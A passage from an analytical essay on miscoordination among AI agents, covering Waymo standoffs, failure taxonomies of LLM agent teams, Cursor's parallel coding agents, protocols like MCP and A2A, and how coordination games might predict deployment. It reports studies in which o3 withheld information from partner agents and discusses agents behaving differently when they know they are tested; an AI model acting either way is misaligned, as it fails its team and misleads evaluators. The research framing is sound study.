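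California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 case in which two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van while a third, coming the other way, had stopped, apparently while trying to pass the van. Banafa, an AI expert, told the outlet that each car "acts independently to stay safe", which can cause confusion when cars face each other in a tight space. This matches what Hayler and colleagues say about the 2024 video.

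*Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, in Miami New Times, describes a clip of two Waymos sitting still at a junction until one turned right. The clip lasts only 21 seconds, so if the cars were waiting for each other, the standoff may have been fairly short. The date is unclear, and Waymo did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

Waymo said that two of its empty cars made "minor contact at low speed" while turning around in a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The two cars blocked a third Waymo. The first two may have misjudged each other's next move, but a sensing error could also have caused the contact.

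Cars that run the same software can also fail together even when they don't need to coordinate. The Miami Herald reported that three Waymos in Atlanta stopped at a broken traffic light that was flashing red and blocked all the lanes in one direction. Each would probably have stopped there alone. Fortune (2023) reported that a bystander saw cars from Cruise, a Waymo rival at the time, turn into the same bike lane one after another. These are correlated failures, in which one flaw affects many copies of the software. Letting the copies communicate wouldn't necessarily fix the flaw.

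All the standoffs described here involve cars from a single company. They show that identical agents can get in each other's way in actual use, but they are not evidence that agents from different developers follow mismatched conventions.

### Failure records from teams of language models

Outsiders can rarely see what a car's software computed. Language-model agents leave a more informative record because they write out their messages and many of their actions. Researchers call the record of one run a trace.

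In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework, although the tasks also differed between frameworks. Developers use these frameworks in practice, but the tasks come from benchmarks, so the study falls between a laboratory game and deployment.

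Six experts read a smaller set of traces in detail and drew up a list of 14 failure types, known as MAST. To check the list, annotators labelled some traces independently. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection.

The 14 types fall into three categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an early breakdown, which changed somewhat as the collection grew.

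| Category | Early breakdown | Later breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| System design, such as unclear roles or no rule for stopping | 42% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | 32.3% |
| Poor checking, or stopping at the wrong time | 21% | 23.5% |

The later figure for system design comes from Cemri and colleagues. The 32.3% comes from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which presents it as a result for its own agents. But the paper probably repeats Cemri and colleagues' figures, because its share for one failure type is identical to theirs. The final 23.5% is the remainder.

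These are shares of the failures that the annotators recorded, so they don't mean that a third of all tasks fail because of misalignment. The category is also much broader than miscoordination. As *ToMAS* (2026) explains it, agents in these cases don't correctly track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. It has six types, and some of them, such as drifting away from the task, need no partner at all. Five of the six are:

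- drifting away from the task (7.4%)
- going ahead without asking about something unclear (6.8%)
- restarting the conversation for no reason (2.2%)
- ignoring another agent's input (1.9%)
- withholding information (0.8%)

These add up to 19.1%. The other 13.2% belongs to a sixth type, in which an agent's action doesn't match its reasoning. Failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information most clearly involve another agent, and together they make up 9.5% of all recorded failures.

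Cemri and colleagues give an example of withheld information. One agent knew what kind of username a login required but didn't tell its supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't ask, the login kept failing, and the team gave up. Both agents wanted the login to work, but they failed because one lacked a fact the other had, not because their conventions conflicted.

Convention mismatches have no type of their own, and some may be classified under system design. In the rounding example from the coding studies, eight agents failed because nobody had told them when to round. An annotator could blame a poor specification, because the developer left out a rule, or misalignment, because the agents made different assumptions. The choice of label depends on who could have prevented the failure. If one developer controls all the agents, the missing rule is the more useful diagnosis, since adding it solves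 the problem. If the agents come from different developers, there may be nobody who can add the rule, and the agents have to cope without it.

### Later records and surveys

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a more detailed count for systems in which agents discuss an answer, often under a moderator or supervisor. It records coordination or orchestration failures in 1,702 traces, with 1,860 failure labels in total because one trace can have several such failures.

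| What went wrong | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The group drifted or kept changing direction | 884 | 48% |
| Roles, permissions or access to information caused problems | 404 | 22% |
| The moderator didn't follow up properly between rounds | 351 | 19% |
| The final step chose the wrong answer despite useful signals from the agents | 221 | 12% |

A group that keeps changing direction may resemble the copying agents in the lever game, which swap levers forever, or its agents may be confused about the question. The last two rows mostly describe a bad supervisor. These counts therefore give, at best, an upper limit on the share of labels that reflect miscoordination between equals.

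Combining such studies is risky because they use the labels differently. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, code 2.4 of the MAST list means withholding information. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examines teams of forecasting agents, the same code means that agents interpret the same target differently, which is much closer to a convention mismatch. In the same paper, communication breakdowns also include a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Those agents agreed too easily, which is almost the opposite problem.

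Practitioners also report coordination problems. In a survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), one respondent wrote that in multi-agent systems "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents". Several respondents described failures specific to such systems, including misread messages and pairs of tasks that each required the other to be finished first. These are the respondents' impressions, and the survey does not give a rate for such failures.

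The paper suggests separating failures such as misread messages from lower-level faults such as race conditions. In a race condition, two programs use the same data at once, and the result depends on which finishes first. Software that controls access to the data can prevent this even if the agents don't understand each other, but it can't stop an agent from misunderstanding a message that arrived intact.

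### Hundreds of coding agents at Cursor

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has run hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes what went wrong. The projects included a web browser written from scratch and changes to Cursor's own code, so this account is closer to everyday use than the benchmark traces are.

At first, all the agents had equal status. Each looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the file had a lock that only one agent could hold at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three.

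Part of that loss was ordinary queuing, since Lin says the lock slowed the work even when it functioned correctly. The forgotten locks are closer to miscoordination. The agents had a shared convention, but they didn't follow it reliably.

The developers then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was simpler and more robust, but it exposed the agents' tendency to make small, safe changes and avoid difficult tasks. No agent took responsibility for finishing a whole feature, and work went on for long periods without progress.

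As with the Waymo cars, agents in the same position all acted cautiously and left the necessary move to another agent. But Lin doesn't report whether an agent working alone would also have avoided the hard tasks. If so, the problem would mostly be a general preference for easy work rather than poor coordination.

Assigning different roles solved most of the problems. Planners explored the code and created tasks, sometimes with the help of sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed a task and submitted the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. The browser project ran for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. Lin reports "minimal conflicts" between its hundreds of workers.

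This arrangement removes most situations in which workers would need a convention. They don't have to decide who takes which task, because the planner divides the work into tasks. The team also tried an integrator that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it created new bottlenecks and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Cursor also uses different models for different roles. Lin, for example, found GPT-5.2 better at planning than GPT-5.1-Codex. Different models can evidently work together when one company writes the prompts and assigns the roles, but this doesn't show how well they would work together if separate companies had set them up.

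The account is also limited because it is a company's report on its own product. Lin doesn't say how many conflicts occurred, and he doesn't compare the arrangements on the same project. He also writes that coordination is still hard and that the agents still need regular fresh starts to keep from drifting.

### Why incident records don't supply a rate

To calculate how often agents miscoordinate, one needs the number of occasions on which they had to coordinate as well as the number of failures. Let N be the number of such encounters, *p* the share that fail and *r* the chance that a failure becomes public. The expected number of public cases is then

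K = N × *p* × *r*.

For driverless cars, only K is even roughly known. Waymo publishes its cars' mileage, which had reached 33 million miles without a human driver by September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The mileage doesn't show how often two of its cars met where only one could pass. Suppose five failures are public and half of all failures become public, so there were ten in total. The failure rate would be 1% if there were 1,000 such meetings, but 0.01% if there were 100,000.

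Counting failures per mile would also be misleading as fleets grow. If a company doubles the number of cars in a city, the miles driven roughly double, but the number of possible pairs of cars roughly quadruples. Failures per mile would therefore double even if the cars handled each meeting as well as before.

The chance that a failure becomes public is just as uncertain. Official reports focus on collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has a detailed report about a cyclist who touched a stationary Waymo in July 2024 and then fell, but there may be no such report when two cars merely wait for each other. Fortune reported in 2023 that a San Francisco agency learned of some blocked lanes from news reports and social media. Odd or funny incidents are more likely to appear in those sources, and few people would post a video of two Waymos passing each other normally.

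Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show which ones were miscoordination, because that depends on the agents' goals, which outsiders usually can't see. When one Waymo doesn't reverse for another in a narrow street, that is miscoordination if both are meant to keep the whole fleet moving. But it could be a mild conflict if each is meant to finish its own trip quickly, because their goals then partly differ. The same question arises for teams of language models whose instructions conflict, for example if one agent has to finish quickly and another has to reject any flawed work.

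Developers often organise their agents in ways that keep many failures from being recorded. Hammond and colleagues note that existing multi-agent systems often operate under tight control, as in automated warehouses. Cursor's planners hand out separate tasks, and its workers repair conflicts before anyone counts them. Other developers may avoid teams altogether because, as *ToMAS* notes, simpler systems generally do better for the same cost. A low number of reported failures may therefore reflect good supervision, and would be weak evidence of how agents coordinate when they meet without a common supervisor.

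A useful record would include every encounter, whether or not it went wrong, along with each agent's instructions and any intervention by a person or another program. Waymo could probably compile part of this record for its own cars, such as how often two of them meet at a narrow passage and how long they take to get through. Both companies would have to share their logs to record encounters between different companies' cars.

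## Whether test failures predict miscoordination in deployment

Because the failure rate of deployed agents is unknown, concern about miscoordination rests largely on an inference from games. The inference assumes that a game isolates an ability, such as noticing that a partner may read a signal differently; that deployed agents need that ability; and that nothing else in deployment substitutes for it. If all three assumptions hold, agents that fail in the game will also fail in deployment.

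Hayler and colleagues argue that if language models write the navigation programs of self-driving cars, failures in the game Narrow Tunnel "would likely translate to analogous failures in the real world". In the game, two agents must swap ends through a gap that fits only one at a time. Each premise needs its own evidence, and that evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

### What a low score measures

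A low score can result from how a test is set up. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 out of 25 in two-player Hanabi on SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a simple prompt, and it scored 14.2. Anyone using these scores to predict miscoordination in deployment would first have to know which set-up the deployment resembles.

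Very small games reduce this problem, but a failure in one can still have several causes. In Cat & Dog, for example, Alice may use the light because she overlooks its ambiguity or because she is gambling on how Bob will read it. The difference matters for prediction. If Alice could send messages, she might ask Bob what the light means if she knew she was gambling, since asking carries no penalty, but she would have no reason to ask if she saw no ambiguity.

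Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate such causes. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and each had tasks that required four pieces. Messages were free, a public directory listed who held what, and the copies were told to maximise the group's revenue. In 20 rounds, a simple scripted policy completed 204 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34. When the researchers automated the answers to requests on o3's behalf, the group reached 95% of the scripted policy's output, but when they automated the requests and left o3 to answer them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 can do the work but withholds information.

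However, automation can also change the task. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and reached 50% of the scripted output. Its output fell to 17% when requests were automated. Automation should have helped a model that answers nearly every request, so something else probably went wrong, perhaps because the system sent far more requests than the agents would have. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share.

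### Whether deployed agents face the same problem

Hayler and colleagues chose their games to cover problems they expect in practice, such as choosing a safe fallback or breaking a tie, but they didn't count how often deployed agents meet these problems. The coding benchmark CooperBench doesn't measure that frequency either, because Khatua and colleagues designed its tasks to overlap. The reference solutions for a task's two features conflict in 77.3% of tasks. Someone organising real work would try to avoid giving two programmers such tasks.

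That isn't always possible. *The Collaboration Gap* describes coding agents that each see only part of a program, because it is too long or their access rights differ. They would have to agree on the folder structure, package versions and coding conventions, much as the agents in the mazes had to agree on coordinates. The case is plausible, but the paper offers it as an analogy and has no data on how common it is.

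The type of agent also matters. In Narrow Tunnel, programs that different models had written in advance clashed over who should wait, while models prompted for each move rarely got stuck. The clashes are therefore relevant to a car company only if it uses programs of this kind and releases them without testing them against other cars.

### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Hayler and colleagues say that strong performance on their games is "necessary but not sufficient" for robust coordination in the real world. Few people would dispute that it is insufficient, since real tasks also require planning, memory and technical skill. The claim that it is necessary is much stronger, because it implies that agents that do badly in the games can't coordinate robustly anywhere.

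Models that fail a coordination test can still coordinate in deployment if a protocol, a message channel or a supervising program makes the missing ability unnecessary. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost 10 points in Cat & Dog because they gave the light opposite meanings. They would not have to guess in a warehouse where the manual defines what each light means. They could also succeed if Alice could write the word "cat", or if a supervising program could see the animal and tell Bob what to do.

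The claim is easier to defend in a narrower form, which is that agents need the ability if they face the game's problem without an agreed rule, can't communicate in time and have nobody to decide for them. This is close to true by definition, but it helps developers know which conditions to look for. It also fits zero-shot coordination, the setting Hayler and colleagues study.

When text agents played Hayler and colleagues' small version of Hanabi, most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions, as in Cat & Dog. A common one involved the Good Touch Principle, the convention that players hint only at cards the team will eventually play. The player receiving the hint assumed that this convention applied, but the player giving it did not follow it. The same kind of failure therefore appears in a harder game. But Hanabi also rules out free conversation and has no referee, so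 this result can't show how agents would perform with those aids.

Two other studies expect miscoordination to be worse in deployment because their test tasks are simple. *The Collaboration Gap* conjectures that agents will lose more from working together in complex real uses than they do in mazes. Yadav and colleagues expect their results to understate the problem because real agents also face communication costs and competing incentives. But deployment also adds aids to coordination, which weakens both arguments. On CooperBench tasks, better organisation was enough to bring a pair back to the level of a single agent.

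### What communication standards cover

The most obvious aid to coordination is a shared standard. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. It connects applications built on language models to external tools and resources (InfoQ, 2025). Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates a task to another.

Rival companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now support both standards through the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation announced in December 2025. Its founding projects were MCP, an agent framework called goose, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, A2A joined them on 17 August 2026, and the foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

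Membership makes wide adoption more likely, but it doesn't show how many deployed agents use the protocols or whether they use them in compatible ways. InfoQ quotes the programmer Simon Willison on a widely copied OpenAI interface that already has dozens of slightly incompatible implementations.

MCP connects an agent to tools and data, so two agents can both use it and still have no agreement about how to treat each other. A2A comes closer to coordination because it lets one agent delegate a task to another. The two agents then have different roles, which could prevent a deadlock in which each waits for the other to go first. Two agents of equal standing that work for different owners don't get roles this way.

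Agents can share a format and a reliable connection and still interpret a message differently. The two maze agents that disagreed about "(1, 2)" received every character correctly. A stricter standard with separate fields for row and column would have prevented this, and an AGENTS.md file could have told the eight coding agents when to round their numbers. But in both cases, someone has to foresee the ambiguity and write down the rule.

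*The Collaboration Gap* argues that standards can't be a complete solution because no protocol can cover every situation in advance and nobody can force all parties to use one. The first problem is less serious, since a standard can handle the most common and most serious cases and leave the rest to plain language. Enforcement is harder, especially where no authority governs all the agents. Where one does, it can set the rules, as a government does for everyone on its roads and the owner of an online marketplace can do for every agent that trades there.

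A standard can also prescribe behaviour. Yadav and colleagues told the agents in their information-sharing task to request what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once. These instructions roughly doubled the output of models that struggled to carry out the task. Models that withheld information responded better to a small reward for sharing. The coordination-friendly definition also prescribes behaviour, but more generally than these instructions.

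### Planners, repeated contact and repair

A central planner can do more than a message format because it can settle questions the agents would otherwise have to settle themselves. For example, Cursor's planners divided a large coding project so that hundreds of workers rarely had to coordinate. This works when one company controls all the agents. Agents from different companies may accept a shared planner for a joint project, but two cars that meet on a narrow street usually have no shared planner.

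Repeated contact can help without any central authority. Suppose Alice and Bob play Cat & Dog *n* times and see the result each time, and Alice always uses the same code. If Bob is equally likely to start with either reading, using the light earns 0 points on average in the first game. Bob then knows the code, so they earn 10 in each later game, or 10(*n* − 1) in total. Removing the wall every time earns 5*n*. The light is better once

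10(*n* − 1) > 5*n*,

or from the third game on. Agents that expect to meet only once or twice have no reason to learn a code in this way, and agents for which one failure means a collision can't afford the first attempt.

Two particular cars may meet only once, while their companies' software interacts every day through other cars. The companies could learn from those encounters if they kept records, updated their fleets, and agreed on which of them should change.

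Common training data can give models a convention that nobody planned. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs written by different companies' models mostly agreed on A for 1 and C for 2. In full Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues found that a pair of different language models scored between the two models' self-play scores, unlike the reinforcement-learning agents whose scores collapsed. But shared habits didn't produce a common meaning for the light in Cat & Dog, and they can hinder agents that need to act differently from each other.

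Finally, people or software can repair a failure before it does harm, as automatic merging did with many conflicting edits in CooperBench. But repair takes time, and someone has to notice the failure and have access to both agents' work. When the agents belong to different companies, each operator may see only what its own agent did.

The premise that nothing replaces the ability is therefore false for many systems that one company controls. It is more plausible for brief encounters between agents with different owners, where nobody can add a missing rule on the spot and the agents have little time to talk or learn. Cross-play tests matter most for these encounters, which also have the fewest public records.

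### Three different predictions

The claim that games predict deployment failures could mean that they predict what kind of failure will occur, which pairs of models will do worst, or how often failures will happen, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is easiest to predict that a kind of failure will occur at least once. If it has probability *p* in each of *N* independent encounters, the chance of at least one failure is

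1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at one in 10,000 and 50,000 encounters, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. A single well-recorded case would confirm such a prediction. The logs would have to show that the agents followed different conventions, and a rerun in which both follow the same convention should succeed. The 2024 video of two Waymo cars doesn't confirm a prediction, because Hayler and colleagues modelled Narrow Tunnel on it afterwards.

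To predict which pairs will do worst, researchers need results for many pairs in both the games and an applied task. The pairs' rankings in the two can match even if failures are much rarer in the applied task, but they may differ if planners or standards help some pairs more than others.

Predicting a rate is hardest. Let *s* be the share of encounters in which the agents need a convention they don't share, *u* the share of those in which nothing else settles the matter, and *f* the share of these that then fail. The overall failure rate is

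*s* × *u* × *f*.

Suppose *s* is 2%, *u* is 10% and *f* is 50%. The agents then fail in 0.1% of encounters. If a better planner lowers *u* to 1%, the rate falls to 0.01% without any change to the models. A game can at best estimate *f*. Estimating *s* and *u* requires a representative sample of real encounters.

The same formula shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose one pair of models fails in 50% of games and another in 10%. If the weaker pair works under a planner that leaves 1% of problems unsettled, and the stronger pair has no planner and must settle them all itself, the weaker pair will fail less often in deployment.

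### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have tested whether the cross-play scores of pairs of different models in games predict how well the same pairs do in applied work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) came closest in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six games from behavioural economics, with ten copies of one model in each game. They then used the same models for a longer task in which four teams of two or three agents, working on a shared budget, analysed data and wrote a scientific report. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

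The researchers found that behaviour in the games predicted these scores after controlling for model size and three tests of general ability, but the direction of the relationship varied. In the Weakest-Link game, each player chooses an effort level and everyone's reward depends on the lowest one. Models that chose higher effort wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality.

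O-Ring was the only game in which the relationship had the same direction for all three scores. Each player takes units from a shared pool to improve its own work, and a group's output depends on the product of its members' quality levels. Models that took more produced worse reports. Kumar and colleagues interpret this to mean that saving shared resources helps teams, but the payoffs make that interpretation uncertain. If all ten players take 6 units, each group produces about 54 and the system passes its threshold of 50, but if they all take 5, each group produces only 23 and everyone fails. Taking less therefore helps only down to 6 units, and a model that takes too little would look restrained in this analysis.

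The precision of these results is also doubtful. The analysis has 3,473 rows, but a model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its rows, so the evidence on whether that behaviour matters comes from only 41 independent models. The main regression doesn't account for differences between models beyond the measured factors. If those differences made up a tenth of the unexplained variation, the standard errors should be about three times as large. The O-Ring results would still be statistically significant, but none of the Weakest-Link results would.

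The study therefore gives some evidence that behaviour in a game can be related to applied teamwork. It doesn't show that convention mismatches carry over from games to applied work, because every team consisted of copies of one model and most of the games involve a conflict between private gain and the common good.

Other studies relate game results only to other game results. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) correlates models' Hanabi scores with a measure of how well they understood each other's hints, but that measure comes from the same matches. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on Hanabi data, and its score in a separate cooperative guessing game rose by 11 percentage points. This is better evidence of a common ability than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. But the training also improved the model's temporal reasoning and instruction-following,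 so it may have become generally more capable.

The best evidence that game scores can generalise comes from competitive games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates two-player betting games. They ranked 12 models on 50 of these games, then predicted how models would rank on ten new ones. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.96. For six other games made with the same engine, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the pooled correlation was 0.95. It was still 0.90 after they controlled for a general ranking of chatbots, though with only ten models the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 1.00.

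These results don't extend easily to coordination. In a betting game, one number per model can account for most results between pairs. The GENSTRAT ranking correctly identified which model came out ahead in 41 of the 47 pairs that met. In a common-payoff game, one number per model would not show which pairs use different codes. Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative games and practical agent tasks to future work.

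### Designing the missing study

A more direct study would test the same pairs of models in the games, in both roles, and then in an applied task. Ten models would give 45 pairs. CooperBench could serve as the applied task because each pair could do its 652 tasks twice, swapping the two features between the models the second time, for a total of 1,304 runs.

Testing all of them would take 58,680 runs, but a sample would be enough for a first study. If a pair succeeds about 30% of the time, 400 runs of that pair give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. At 400 runs per pair, all 45 pairs need 18,000 runs.

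Researchers should first predict each pair's success from how well its two models do the applied task alone. A general ranking of models isn't a good substitute. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between such a ranking and performance in their information-sharing task, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so ability might matter a lot or hardly at all.

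The next step is to add the game scores and see whether the predictions improve for pairs left out of the fitting. To imitate the arrival of a new model, the researchers should hold out all nine pairs that contain one model, fit the prediction on the other 36, and repeat this for each model. Holding out random pairs would be too easy a test, because both models in a held-out pair would still appear in many of the pairs used for fitting.

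In this invented example, model A is new and has nine partners. Among the 36 pairs that don't include A, a pair succeeds 20 percentage points less often than its weaker model does alone. Game scores run from 0 to 1, and each 0.1 above 0.5 adds 4 percentage points to the predicted success rate. The table shows four of A's partners.

| A's partner | Weaker model alone | Game score with A | Prediction from solo ability | Prediction with game score | Actual success |
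|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 0.2 | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 0.8 | 30% | 42% | 38% |
| D | 50% | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| E | 40% | 0.7 | 20% | 28% | 27% |

The predictions from solo ability miss by 10, 8, 3 and 7 points, or 7 on average. With the game scores, the errors are 2, 4, 3 and 1 points, or 2.5 on average. The games add useful information in this case because their scores show that A and B are a poor match, although both are strong alone.

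Suppose instead that the four pairs had succeeded 41%, 28%, 31% and 21% of the time. Predictions based on solo ability alone would then have been off by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Adding the game scores would have raised the average error to 8.75 points, so a developer would make better predictions without them.

With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. But researchers can also test whether two particular models coordinate better than their average results with other partners suggest. After each model's average is removed, 35 independent comparisons remain, and a correlation of about 0.33 is significant. Cross-play is meant to measure this compatibility between particular models.

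The study could test the effect of substitutes by running the same applied tasks without messages, with messages and with a central planner. If game scores predicted success only without a planner, developers would know that the games are relevant to systems that lack one. Separate teams should write the prompts and supporting software because, as Hayler and colleagues point out, independent developers are unlikely to combine the same model with the same software. The researchers should publish their predictions before running the applied tasks.

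Even a good result would support only a ranking of pairs. CooperBench has unusually many overlapping tasks, so we can't use its failure rate to estimate the rate in ordinary software work.

### Test awareness, memorised games and new models

Agents may behave differently when they know that someone is testing their coordination. Hayler and colleagues warned the models they tested that a partner might not share their conventions. Deployed agents usually get no such warning, so the game scores could make models look more careful than they would be in use. The scores could also make models look worse at coordinating than they are, if a model treats an abstract game as a puzzle and searches for a clever code that it would never use in deployment.

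A tester could check this by building the choice in Cat & Dog into an ordinary coding job. One agent could tell another what it found either by leaving a marker file whose meaning they have never agreed on or by spending time on a plain report. If a model removes the wall in the game but leaves the ambiguous marker in the coding job, its game score is a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

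Models' training data may also include descriptions of the games. Hu and colleagues described Cat & Dog and its safe solution in 2021, so a newer model could remove the wall because the answer was in its training data. Shared training data can also mislead testers. If all models had learned the same code for the light from the same text, they would score 10 together but might still fail with any signal that the text doesn't mention.

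Generated games reduce this risk. Shadarevian and colleagues accepted only 2,000 of 12,351 generated games after checks such as whether either seat had too large an advantage. A generator for coordination games could vary the labels, the number of equally good codes and the points lost by choosing the safe fallback. It could also calculate the score two players can achieve without any convention, as a reference for each new game.

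Models also change faster than researchers can test every pair. If developers replace one of ten models, 9 of the 45 pairs need new tests, and if they replace five, 35 do. A new version can choose differently from its predecessor, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Cat & Dog.

Small games are quick to run. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, one round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. Developers could repeat the games for every new model, but the results would help only if the relationship between game scores and applied success stayed the same. Researchers could test that by fitting the relationship on one year's models and using it to predict the applied success of pairs of the next year's models.
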